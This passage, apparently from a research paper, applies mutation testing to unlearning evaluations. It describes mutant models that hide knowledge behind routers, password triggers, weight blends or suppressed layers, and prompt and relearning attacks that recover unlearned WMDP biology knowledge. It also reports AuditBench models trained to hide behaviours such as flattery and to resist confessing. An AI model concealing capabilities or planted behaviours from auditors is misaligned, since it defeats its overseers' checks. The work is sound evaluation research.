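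Something similar can happen in a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Unlearning may train the router to avoid the experts that hold the knowledge. *GRIP* (2026) checks for this by forcing an unlearned model to use the same experts as before unlearning and measuring how much its accuracy rises. Whether a routed model has a residual capability depends on the elicitation budget. If the budget allows only prompts and no prompt gets past the switch, the model has no residual capability to detect.

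A password-locked model keeps every fact but outputs it only when the prompt contains a set string. The builder can prove that the facts are there by supplying the string, without relying on the evaluation under test. These models should be hard for any evaluation that searches for a revealing prompt, since an evaluator is very unlikely to guess the password. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), a secret planted behind a trigger survived real unlearning. A check for verbatim recall indicated that the model had forgotten the secret, but the trigger still produced it in full.

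Blending takes a weighted average of the weights of a knowing model and a clean one:

$$\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{knowing}}$$

Blending models requires no training, and testing a series of values for $\lambda$ should show how little remaining capability an evaluation can detect. But the two ends of the series are the only points where the builder already knows what the model retains. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) blended original models with unlearned ones and found that forgetting did not increase evenly. Blends could behave much like the original over most of the range before forgetting rose sharply. An equal blend might therefore keep nearly all the facts or hardly any, so the builder has to measure each blend.

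The last operator is to run a real unlearning method and stop it early. This probably comes closest to how unlearning fails in practice, but it gives the weakest ground truth, because nobody planted a known amount of knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that models with similar scores on behavioural tests could differ widely in how much of the forgotten knowledge remained accessible inside them, even when the same method had produced them. The blending experiments suggest that unlearning first stops a model from reproducing the target text and only later affects the underlying knowledge, so models stopped early should be difficult cases for evaluations that score recitation. The builder needs a separate test to establish what each model still knows. If that test is relearning, the model cannot be used to judge a relearning evaluation.

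### How much to keep and how well to hide it

A mutant meant to pass for a successfully unlearned model has to resemble one. Kaleem accepts a model only if it answers at most 15% of the target questions, keeps at least 80% of the knowing model's accuracy on the retained facts, and has at most 20% higher perplexity than the knowing model on ordinary text (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). Some ways of hiding knowledge do too much damage to meet such a standard. Yang and Yeung tried erasing the model's internal representations of the target names and answers, but the retained facts survived well enough in only 3 of 45 cases. In the other 42, the damage alone could be enough for an evaluation to detect the mutant.

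A builder can also hide a fact too thoroughly. In Kaleem's never-taught GPT-2 models, the right answer had an average log-probability of about −9, where zero would mean certainty. In the two suppressed models, the averages were −46 and −28. Lack of training on a person's birthplace wouldn't make the right answer that unlikely, so such a low probability is itself a clue that the fact was hidden. Part of the drop came from general damage, because answers about people none of the models had learned about also became less likely. Even so, an evaluation might detect these mutants because of how Kaleem built them, yet fail to detect knowledge that a real method had hidden less heavily.

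Using several strengths of each operator is safer. DeepCrime's search for the mildest detectable fault is a good way to choose them, but the builder should not run the evaluation under test to do so, because the resulting mutants would be at the limit of what that evaluation can detect. Choosing settings carefully also saves work. Ahmed and Makedonski cut the number of mutants by up to 55.6% by selecting settings that gave hard and realistic ones, without making the typical mutant easier to catch or less realistic.

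The number of random seeds matters because two models trained the same way still differ. Yang and Yeung rebuilt a clean model three times in each of five model families and compared the copies fact by fact. In the median family, the probability of one fact in ten changed by a factor of more than 2.5 (0.93 nats, or natural-log units). In the noisiest family, the factor was about 19. With a single clean control, an evaluator could easily mistake such a shift for leftover knowledge. Three copies of each model seem a sensible minimum, with more if the noise is large.

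The facts should be harmless and invented. A password-locked model that kept real knowledge of bioweapons would be dangerous to store, and nobody could responsibly publish it for others to check. Invented facts also make clean controls easy to produce, as with TOFU.

The planted facts must be hard to guess as well as fictional. Yang and Yeung found that a model retrained without TOFU's target authors still predicted the answers about them quite well, with a loss of about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 for questions new to the model. They attribute this to the answers' recognisable style. Randomly pairing made-up names with cities avoids the problem, but an evaluation's success at detecting a hidden birthplace may be weak evidence that it can detect hidden knowledge of virology.

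### Building clean controls

For invented facts, the builder repeats the training from the base model without the target records. In Kaleem's experiment, this left 540 of 972 records. The resulting models answered 2 to 6% of the target questions correctly, compared with about 8% expected from guessing among the 12 possible cities.

The base model would be a poor substitute for a retrained control, because it has not learned the retained facts. Yang and Yeung measured a loss of 6.6 on those facts for the base model and 2.4 for a properly retrained control. An evaluation could distinguish the base model from a mutant by this difference alone, without detecting the target knowledge.

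Leaving out records also shortens the training. With the same number of passes through the data, Kaleem's controls trained on little more than half as much text as the knowing model. *OpenUnlearning* replaces the missing records with other text. Some of its 30 unknowing models train on the target questions with wrong answers, and others on biographies of real celebrities in place of the fictional authors. However, a model that has learned the wrong birthplace for someone may avoid the right answer more strongly than an ignorant model would. Training on facts about other invented people would match the amount of training without this side effect.

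For real knowledge, clean controls have to come from filtered pretraining data. The best-known example is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, which uses filtering to make openly released models resistant to tampering. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), their results show that filtered models withstand fine-tuning attacks better than models unlearned after training, as expected if the filtered models never learned the material. This makes them the best available clean controls for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model trained the same way can serve as the model that has the knowledge.

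Filtering can remove too little or too much. Accurately labelling a pretraining corpus is difficult because of its scale, as *Beyond Data Filtering* notes, so some of the target material may remain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often occur inside otherwise benign documents, so a filter that drops whole documents also discards harmless text. It studies filtering individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead. If the control lacks ordinary biology knowledge as well as the dangerous kind, an evaluator who compares it with an unlearned model may mistake the unlearned model's harmless knowledge for a residual capability.

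Another approach, which *Beyond Data Filtering* calls knowledge localization, is to steer the target knowledge into designated weights during training and delete those weights afterwards. One training run would then produce both a model that has the knowledge and a candidate control. But the control lacks the knowledge only if none of it was stored in other weights, which is the kind of claim removal evaluations are meant to test.

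### A small suite

Kaleem's 156 invented people, each with a birthplace drawn from 12 cities, are good material for a complete suite. The model should forget 48 of them, keep 60 and never learn about the other 48. Kaleem built knowing, never-taught and suppressed models, and acknowledges that freezing the lower layers covers only one kind of hiding. The suite below adds the other operators. Each row represents three models with different random seeds, for a total of 39, all starting from the same small base model.

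| Models | How the builder makes them | Target facts kept | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1–K3, knowing | Train on the 48 targets and the 60 retained people | All 48 | Ordinary questions |
| C1–C3, clean | Train on the 60 retained people only | None | Training records |
| D1–D3, clean with substitutes | Train on the 60 retained people and 48 new invented ones | None | Training records |
| A1–A3, partial | Train on the 60 retained people and 3 targets | 3 | Training records, ordinary questions |
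| B1–B3, partial | Train on the 60 retained people and 12 targets | 12 | Training records, ordinary questions |
| H1–H3, one language | Train as for K, but with the targets only in Hindi | All 48, in Hindi | Questions in Hindi |
| S1–S3, suppressed | Unlearn K, changing only the last layer | All 48, below the last layer | Unchanged lower layers |
| T1–T3, suppressed | Unlearn K, changing only the top quarter of the layers | Whatever the lower layers encode | Unchanged lower layers |
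| R1–R3, routed | Send questions that name a target to C and all others to K | All 48, inside K | Answers with the switch removed |
| L1–L3, locked | Train K to give the target facts only after a password | All 48 | Answers with the password |
| V1–V3, blended | Average the weights, 75% K and 25% C | To be measured | Separate test |
| W1–W3, blended | Average the weights, 50% K and 50% C | To be measured | Separate test |
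| E1–E3, stopped early | Unlearn K, but stop before the method has finished | To be measured | Separate test |

The first nine models are references, and the other 30 are mutants. The K models are too easy to catch to be useful mutants, but they show whether the evaluation code works. In an earlier version of Kaleem's study, a prompt-padding bug made a model that had learned every target fact appear to have learned only 38% of them. Without a model known to have learned the facts, that figure might have looked like partial forgetting.

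Before using the mutants, the builder checks that each one is what the table describes. The H models tested in English, and the L models tested without the password, should do no better than the C models. For the suppressed models, the builder has to confirm, as Kaleem did, that K's lower layers encode the facts. The V, W and E models need a test of their own, and the builder excludes any that are no different from the clean controls, since these are equivalent mutants. The 48 people that no model learned about provide a further check. If an evaluation reports leftover knowledge of them, the result is probably due to damage or chance.

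The A models show why the suite needs mutants without concealment. Each A model retains three birthplaces and should get about four of the other 45 right by guessing. Its expected score is about 7 out of 48, or 14%, which is below Kaleem's 15% limit for successful forgetting. A model that guessed every answer would get at least 7 right about one time in ten. An evaluation that relies on average accuracy will therefore have trouble detecting what the A models retain, even without concealment. The B models should score about 31%, which is above the limit.

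Building the suite takes little compute because the models can be small. Kaleem trained GPT-2 on an ordinary processor and a model of 600 million parameters on a single graphics card. Nine of the 39 models, the routed and blended ones, need no training of their own.

An evaluator who uses the suite to set a detection threshold should hold out some operators when setting it. Riccio and colleagues tried something similar with image networks. They added test inputs designed to detect all but one of the known mutants, and the enlarged test sets detected the omitted mutant 82% of the time on average. The evaluator could set the threshold with the partial and blended models and save the routed, locked and stopped-early ones for the final count.

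## When an evaluation has detected a mutant

In software, a test kills a mutant by giving a different result from the one it gives on the original program. A removal evaluation produces accuracies, losses or training curves, so somebody has to decide which values mean that the capability remains. An evaluation detects a mutant when a rule that the evaluator fixed before anyone saw the mutant's results classifies those results as showing that the capability remains. The rule has to specify the questions, the scoring, the elicitation procedure, the number of runs, the models used for comparison and the cut-off. It has to be fixed beforehand because an evaluator who picks the cut-off afterwards can place it just below whatever the mutant scored.

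A change in a metric is not enough to show that an evaluation has detected a mutant. If a mutant answers five of 48 target questions correctly and a clean control answers four, the difference is one that could easily occur between two clean controls. Restored performance after further training is not enough either, because the training may have taught the model the answers rather than uncovered old knowledge.

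### Why one run is not enough

An ordinary program usually gives the same output for the same input, so a single difference is enough to kill a mutant. But Humbatova and colleagues point out that training the same neural network twice can produce different answers to the same input. One different answer therefore doesn't prove that a planted fault caused the difference.

Overall accuracy also varies from run to run, so the verdict on a mutant can depend on which run the tester looks at. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, tested the rule that a mutant is dead if its accuracy falls by more than a fixed amount. When they shuffled some of the weights in a digit classifier, the mutant counted as dead in 56% of runs with a cut-off of 1%, and in 16% with a cut-off of 5%.

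They proposed comparing groups of models instead. The tester trains the original network $n$ times and the mutant $n$ times, and measures the accuracy of every copy. The mutant is dead if the difference between the groups is both statistically significant and reasonably large. In the version that DeepCrime uses,

$$\text{killed} \iff p < 0.05 \ \text{ and } \ |d| \ge 0.5, \qquad d = \frac{\bar A_M - \bar A_N}{s}$$

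where $\bar A_M$ and $\bar A_N$ are the average accuracies of the mutant and the original, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. The quantity $d$, called Cohen's $d$, expresses the difference in units of ordinary variation. The p-value comes from a generalized linear model, which for two groups is essentially a t-test. Jahangirova and Tonella had accepted any $d$ of at least 0.2, but they also required enough runs for a statistical power above 0.95. *Deep4ge* (2026) still uses DeepCrime's thresholds, with 15 trainings of each network where DeepCrime used 20.

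The A models from the suite above, which keep three of the 48 birthplaces, make a good example. They should answer about seven questions correctly, and a clean control about four. Suppose a builder trains five models of each kind and gets these made-up results:

| Models | Correct answers out of 48 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean controls | 3, 5, 4, 2, 6 | 4 | 1.58 |
| A models | 6, 8, 5, 9, 7 | 7 | 1.58 |

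The effect size is $d = 3/1.58 \approx 1.9$. The t-statistic is $3/(1.58\sqrt{2/5}) = 3.0$ with 8 degrees of freedom, so $p \approx 0.017$. Both conditions hold, so the evaluation detects the mutant. But a builder who trained only one model of each kind might have got the control that scored 6 and the A model that scored 5.

Both conditions are needed. If the A models had averaged five correct answers with the same spread, $d$ would be 0.63 but $p$ would be 0.35, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 models of each kind, a difference of 0.4 answers would give $p \approx 0.012$, but $d$ would be 0.25, which is too small to count. With only three models of each kind and the same averages and spread as in the table, $p$ would rise to 0.08 and the evaluation would not detect the mutant. A test based on ranks could not reach significance at all with so few models.

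This criterion applies to a kind of mutant, but a removal evaluation usually has to judge one model. If a single unlearned model gets seven answers right, its t-statistic against the five clean controls is $3/(1.58\sqrt{1+1/5}) \approx 1.73$ with 4 degrees of freedom, which gives $p \approx 0.16$. The same quiz can therefore distinguish mutants from clean controls on average without detecting any individual mutant. A safer way to validate a removal evaluation is to apply the verdict rule to each mutant separately and report how many it detects.

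Even a verdict on groups of models depends on which models each group contains. For *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) trained 200 healthy copies of a digit classifier and 200 copies at each of five levels of missing training data. They repeatedly drew 20 healthy copies and 20 with missing data, and applied DeepCrime's rule to them.

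| Training data removed | Share of comparisons in which the rule reported a mutant |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% in the first row is roughly what a significance level of 5% should produce. The middle rows are more troubling, because two testers who each trained their own copies of the 12.38% mutant would disagree about half the time. Tambon and colleagues therefore replace the single yes or no with an estimate of the probability that the rule kills a mutant. Ahmed and Makedonski do the same for individual test inputs, by measuring the share of retrained copies in which an input exposes the fault. Reporting that a removal evaluation caught 17 of 20 copies is likewise much more informative than reporting that it caught the mutant.

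It also matters which step the builder repeats. Unlearning researchers often train one model and run the unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show why this can mislead. If $I$ separately trained models each go through unlearning $J$ times, the variance of the average result is

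$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

so extra unlearning runs shrink only the second term. In their image experiments, the accuracy of UNSIR on a forgotten class had an average variance of 38.6 from training and 22.9 from unlearning, in squared percentage points. Unlearning one trained model ten times would leave a standard error of 6.4 points, while unlearning ten trained models once each would leave 2.5. With a corrected implementation of SSD, repeated runs on the same trained model gave identical results, which would suggest that there was no noise at all. Across different trained models, the standard deviation was about 21 points.

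When the target was a subclass, however, the method that trains on random labels varied more between unlearning runs than between training runs. Still, the builder of the suite above should start S1, S2 and S3 from K1, K2 and K3, rather than make all three from K1. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, so the extra training time is small for models of this size.

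### Evaluations that supply the answers

Repeated runs protect against chance, but they don't help if the elicitation procedure adds knowledge every time. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and scored them only on other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Other evaluators train on harmless data that excludes the target facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states the underlying assumption that a model retrained without the target facts should ideally not recover them from such data.

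In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues checked a version of that assumption with Phi-1.5, a language model that could not have learned about TOFU's fictional authors because it was released before TOFU existed. The researchers turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly.

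They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU, which help a model pick the right answer without knowing anything about the author. Alternatively, if the split separated an author's ten questions, the training questions could have revealed facts about people in the held-out ones. Either way, the gain can't be leftover knowledge, because Phi-1.5 had none to begin with. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily have reported a residual capability.

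Prompts can add information too. Besides retraining the RMU model, Łucki and colleagues attacked it with Enhanced GCG, a method that searches for a string of 100 tokens to place before every question. The search favours strings that make the unlearned model answer and that bring its activations closer to those of the original model. With such a string, the model reached nearly 55% on WMDP's biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculated whether the string could simply contain the answers. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the string can carry

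$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

There are about 1,300 questions with four options each. Specifying the right option for 55% of them takes

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

A prompt could hold enough information to supply the answers, with room to spare. Guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right, so the theoretical minimum for reaching 55% on four-option questions is about 0.29 bits per question, or some 380 bits in total. This estimate doesn't show whether this prompt did supply the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, and the model would somehow have to decode hundreds of answers from the string.

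Feng and colleagues tried to transfer knowledge from one model to another through a prompt. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it overfitted to the questions, then optimized a prompt on that copy using seven of the questions. When they placed the prompt before the test questions, the ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the prompt carried knowledge from the copy to the ordinary model.

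The ordinary model's 14-point gain has more than one possible explanation. The model had not been through unlearning, and it started well above the 25% expected from guessing. The prompt may have helped it use biology it already knew, or cope better with the multiple-choice format. Optimizing a second prompt on a copy that had not seen the test would help to separate these explanations. Whichever is right, a similar gain in an unlearned model would be weak evidence that unlearning had left hidden knowledge behind, since the ordinary model gained as much with nothing hidden.

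The scoring method can also determine the result. An evaluator can compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D, or look at the text of the answers. With an Enhanced GCG prompt, accuracy was 53.9% when Feng and colleagues scored letters and 26.3% when the model had to write its answer. After fine-tuning, letter-based scores tended to return to their original level, but text-based scores did not recover in the same way, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Models also tended to need fewer examples to relearn when those examples matched the format used for unlearning.

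Feng and colleagues draw two principles from this. The first, minimal information injection, is that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible. They recommend that evaluators state an injection budget, for example in bits of prompt. The second, downstream task awareness, is that evaluators should test the model in the ways people will use it, including free writing, and report the results for each format. They also recommend tests of memorization, such as finding the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text. A positive result is strong evidence that the information is present, but a negative result is weak evidence that it is absent.

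The first principle is hard to follow strictly, since every prompt and training example adds some information. A budget in bits limits what a prompt could contain, but it is a poor measure of how much the model gained from it. Running the same procedure on a clean control measures that gain directly.

### Reading the recovered text

Some language models write out their reasoning in a trace before they answer, so forgotten material can appear in the trace but not in the answer. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) asked how strong this difference is as evidence. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on facts about 60 invented authors. Each author had a canary, a phrase unlikely to occur in other text, and the traces in the training examples repeated the author's biography. They then applied NPO to the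 answers only. To test the model, they gave it the first six tokens of each canary and checked whether the whole phrase appeared.

Before unlearning, the phrase appeared in every answer. Afterwards, it appeared in 60% of answers but 83% of traces. One could read the 23-point gap as a measure of knowledge hidden in the weights, which a test of answers alone would miss.

But the gap depended on things other than the weights. When Li and colleagues replaced the model's own trace with a short sentence that did not contain the canary, the share of answers with the phrase fell from 60% to 37%. In a second model, trained and unlearned with a different random seed, the same replacement raised the share from 68% to 100%. In a third, based on Llama, the gap was −92 points. That model often left out the marker that ends the trace, so the scoring program treated its whole output as the answer. If the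 program had treated the output as the trace, the gap would have been +92 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that a positive gap neither identifies hidden memorization nor rules it out. They are right about the gap, but the traces seem to be better evidence than they allow. In one trace, the model gave an invented novelist's birthplace, date of birth and literary prize from a prompt containing only her name and the start of the canary. Li and colleagues suggest that such output may echo the training template. But the template's contents must still have been in the weights, because a model that had never read about the novelist could hardly have produced them. Li and colleagues did not test such a model. In a further check, they supplied each phrase token by token, and the model's first choice for the next token was right at least 90% of the time. They did not try the wrong author's canary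 in this check.

Multiple-choice tests have a related weakness, because a model can pick the right letter without knowing why it is right. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. For each unlearned version, the researcher found the average difference between its activations and the original model's on forget-set text, then removed that direction from the activations. The RMU version's score rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, and a variant called ILU-RMU rose from 34.3% to 57.9%. The researcher then read a small sample of the text the models wrote for questions whose answers had changed. The reasoning supported the right answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the rest, the text gave no support for the chosen letter, contradicted it or made no sense.

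The remaining 53 to 60% are not necessarily false recoveries. The researcher also read answers that had been right both before and after the intervention, and the reasoning held up in only 60 to 63% of them. Much of the incoherence therefore came from damage that unlearning had already done. The comparison still suggests that letter scores exaggerate recovery, though by less than the 53 to 60% figure implies.

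Repairing such damage can look like recovering knowledge. The same researcher fine-tuned the six versions on school mathematics problems. A version unlearned with GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, gained 27.7 points on the biology questions. It also gained 29.8 points on MMLU, so the training probably restored its general ability to answer questions. The RMU version gained 41.4 points on biology while its MMLU score fell by 3.3, which fits recovered knowledge much better.

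### Counting only the difference

To judge detection fairly, we run the same procedure on clean controls and count only the difference between the mutant's result and theirs. This difference is the excess $\rho_e(M)$ from the definition of residual capability.

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) trained unlearned image generators on the removed images again and compared their relearning speed with that of models retrained only on the retain set. On handwritten digits, the unlearned model regained the lost class more slowly than the control, so its relearning did not indicate leftover knowledge. On photographs of faces, it relearned faster than the control, which indicates that the forgotten data was still encoded in the model.

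Using "the same procedure" means repeating the whole search on each control, with the same number of steps and examples. If the evaluator optimizes a prompt against the unlearned model and only tries that prompt on the control, the prompt may fail there simply because it was fitted to another model. The number of attempts also has to match. If an evaluator tries 16 independent settings and keeps the best, normally distributed noise alone will make the reported score about 1.8 standard deviations too high on average. The same requirements apply when a person reads the outputs and gives the verdict, since human auditors raise false alarms too.

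The evaluator should also compare final scores rather than gains. Suppose unlearning has damaged a model so badly that it scores 26% on the target questions, and further training lifts it to 54%. An undamaged clean control might start at 45% and reach 54% after the same training. The unlearned model has gained 28 points and the control only 9, but the excess is zero because their final scores are equal.

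When evaluators lack a well-matched clean control, as they do for most of what WMDP tests, they can still report how much performance recovered. They should call that recovery a detection only if no plausible control could have reached the same score.

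## The mutation score and what it says about a passed evaluation

The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the evaluation detected. It estimates the evaluation's sensitivity, which in medicine means the share of ill patients that a test detects. Here, it estimates how likely the evaluation is to detect another model that keeps the capability, provided that model was built in the same ways as the mutants.

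Suppose a builder makes ten mutants with each of six operators, and separate checks show that 4 of the 60 are no different from clean controls. An evaluation with questions in several languages and probes of the activations detects 42 of the other 56, so its score is 42/56, or 75%. Leaving in the 4 equivalent mutants would give 42/60, or 70%. *Mutant reduction evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) leaves equivalent mutants in, so its scores are if anything too low.

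The made-up results look like this when we separate the operators:

| Operator | Mutants | Equivalent | Detected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial removal | 10 | 0 | 8 | 80% |
| One language | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Suppressed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Password-locked | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Blended | 10 | 3 | 7 | 100% |
| Stopped early | 10 | 1 | 7 | 78% |
| All | 60 | 4 | 42 | 75% |

The evaluation catches 91% of the mutants from five operators and none from the sixth, which produces password-locked models. An evaluation that caught about three quarters of every kind would have the same overall score but different weaknesses. The overall score also depends on how many mutants of each kind the builder made. It would be 55% with 30 password-locked models and 91% with none. Nobody knows how often real unlearning fails in each of these ways, so there is no basis for choosing a mix, and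 the scores for single operators are more useful than the overall score.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in models with planted behaviours. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a bias toward Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways, training the model on either example conversations or documents about the behaviour, then using one of two kinds of training against confessing. An automated investigator tried to identify the behaviour with various tools. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. With the best tool, which had the model continue pieces of raw text, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall. On the hardest kind of model, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

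### The pass rate on clean controls

A mutation score of 100% is uninformative if the evaluation also flags the clean controls. Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks know this problem because they also test their methods on planted flaws. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), written for NASA, therefore requires specimens without flaws as well. Prosser (2023) lists the absence of such specimens among the problems with NASA's crack-detection data from the 1970s.

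The matching figure for a removal evaluation is its specificity, the share of clean controls that it passes. If it passes 27 of 30, its specificity is 90%. The evaluator has to report specificity next to the mutation score and use the same verdict rule for both, because a stricter threshold raises the mutation score but lowers specificity.

AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of a handbook on aircraft design, recommends at least twice as many uncracked sites as cracked ones when the inspector records only a hit or a miss. By that standard, the 39-model suite described earlier would need at least 60 clean controls for its 30 mutants, but it has only six. The suite covers many ways of hiding a capability, but it has too few controls to give a precise false-alarm rate.

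Testing even a few known models can prevent a wasted experiment. Before the main runs of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the researchers ran their whole scoring procedure on a published model known to be misaligned. They had decided in advance to stop if it scored below 15% misaligned, because a procedure that couldn't detect misalignment couldn't show a large reduction in it. They also scored the model before any fine-tuning, and it produced no misaligned answers.

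### How many mutants a claim needs

A score of 75% from 56 mutants is only an estimate. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score $\hat s$, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat s(1-\hat s)/n}$ and $n$ is the number of non-equivalent mutants. When an evaluation detects every mutant, $\hat s = 1$ and the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty even if there were only ten mutants. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this interval is also too narrow more generally in small samples. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 42 mutants detected out of 56, the Wilson interval runs from 62% to 84%.

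When nothing escapes, the calculation is simpler. If the true sensitivity is $s$ and the mutants are independent, the chance of detecting all $n$ is $s^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $s$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$s_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Mutants, all detected | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

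This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious. Their Bayesian method, which initially treats every sensitivity as equally likely, would give 76% instead of 74% for ten mutants, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

The third row is the basis of a NASA standard. An inspector who has to show 90% detection with 95% confidence needs at least 29 specimens with flaws of the relevant size and must find the flaw in all of them. An evaluator who wants to claim 95% sensitivity with the same confidence needs 59 mutants if none escapes and 93 if one does.

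The same formula applies to the clean controls and to failures. If an evaluation passes all six clean controls in the suite, its specificity could still be as low as 61%. The evaluation that caught none of the ten password-locked models might still catch as many as 26% of such models.

### Mutants that are too alike

These bounds assume that each mutant is a separate piece of evidence. AFGROW warns inspectors not to enlarge a sample by inspecting the same cracks again. An inspector who missed one crack of 29 can't inspect the same set again and report a sample of 58. Testing ten models that differ only in their random seed is close to inspecting the same crack ten times. If all ten have Hindi-only knowledge and an evaluation catches one, it will probably catch the other nine.

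*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addresses the same problem in benchmark questions that share a passage of text. If the scores within a group always agree, the whole group counts as one observation. On one reading test, accounting for the groups roughly tripled the standard error. Suppose an evaluation detects all 60 mutants in a set, but the ten from each operator are always either all detected or all missed. The lower bound on its sensitivity would then be 61%, based on six observations, instead of the 95% that 60 independent observations would give.

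In the 75% example, the ordinary standard error is 5.8 percentage points. Treating the operators as groups in Miller's formula raises it to about 15. That figure is rough, because there are only six groups and Bowyer and colleagues found that grouped intervals are also unreliable in small samples. Running more seeds would show how consistently the evaluation catches a particular recipe, but we would need to test more recipes to support a claim about recipes in general.

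Likewise, if all the mutants start from one base model, the experiment has a base-model sample size of one, however many mutants it contains. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their main results come from a single base model and that the tools may work differently on others.

Some mutants are redundant, which is worse than being dependent. One mutant subsumes another when every test that kills the first must also kill the second, so the second adds no challenge. A quiz that catches a model that openly answers 12 of the 48 target questions should also catch one that openly answers all 48, so the second model is redundant. Adding 40 such easy models to the example would raise the score from 42/56 (75%) to 82/96 (85%) without improving the evaluation.

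This is common in software. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) notes that only a very small fraction of mutants contribute to the testing process. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) cites a large study by Papadakis and colleagues, which found that redundant mutants inflated scores and could change an experiment's conclusions. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) reports that some operators produce far more redundant mutants than others, which skews any random sample.

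*Cerebro* (2021) describes one remedy, the subsuming mutation score, which counts only mutants that harder ones do not make redundant. The industrial study kept its redundant mutants because identifying them requires a very thorough test suite, which its projects lacked. An evaluator with four or five ways of testing a language model is even less able to identify them. A workable substitute is to run a plain quiz first and report separately on the mutants it misses.

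An inflated score can mislead badly because the detection of real faults doesn't rise linearly with the score. Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2018), in *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants*, note that test suites become much better at revealing real faults only once their scores are high. Raising a score from 75% to 85% by adding easy mutants could therefore look like an important gain.

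### What a pass is worth

A developer who has just unlearned a model wants to know how likely it is that the capability is still there after the evaluation found nothing. That depends on three quantities: the probability $\pi$ that the capability remained before anyone ran the evaluation, the sensitivity $s$, and the specificity $c$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{remains} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)\,c}$$

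The top of the fraction is the chance that the capability remains and the evaluation misses it. The second term at the bottom is the chance that the capability has gone and the evaluation correctly passes the model. With a specificity of 90%, the results are:

| Sensitivity | Chance it remains after a pass, if 50% before | Chance it remains after a pass, if 90% before |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 80% |
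| 75% | 22% | 71% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |

At even prior odds, a model that passes an evaluation with 60% sensitivity still has a nearly one in three chance of retaining the capability. At 99% sensitivity, the chance is about one in a hundred. But establishing 99% sensitivity with the usual confidence is difficult, because the evaluator would need to test 299 independent mutants and detect all of them.

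Even odds are also a generous assumption for current methods. Someone who considers the recoveries by Łucki and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger typical should use a prior closer to the one in the last column, where the capability is still more likely present than absent after the model passes an evaluation with 75% sensitivity.

The average sensitivity can also be the wrong number to use. In the example, with even prior odds, a pass leaves a 9% chance that the capability remains if the unlearning method could only have failed in one of the five ways that the evaluation catches 91% of the time. If the method could only have failed by locking the knowledge behind something like a password, the chance after a pass is 53%. This is slightly higher than the 50% before the evaluation, because the evaluation never flags a locked model but wrongly flags one clean control in ten, so a locked model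 is more likely to pass than a clean one. The 22% in the table is right only for someone who expects real failures to occur in the same proportions as the mutants.

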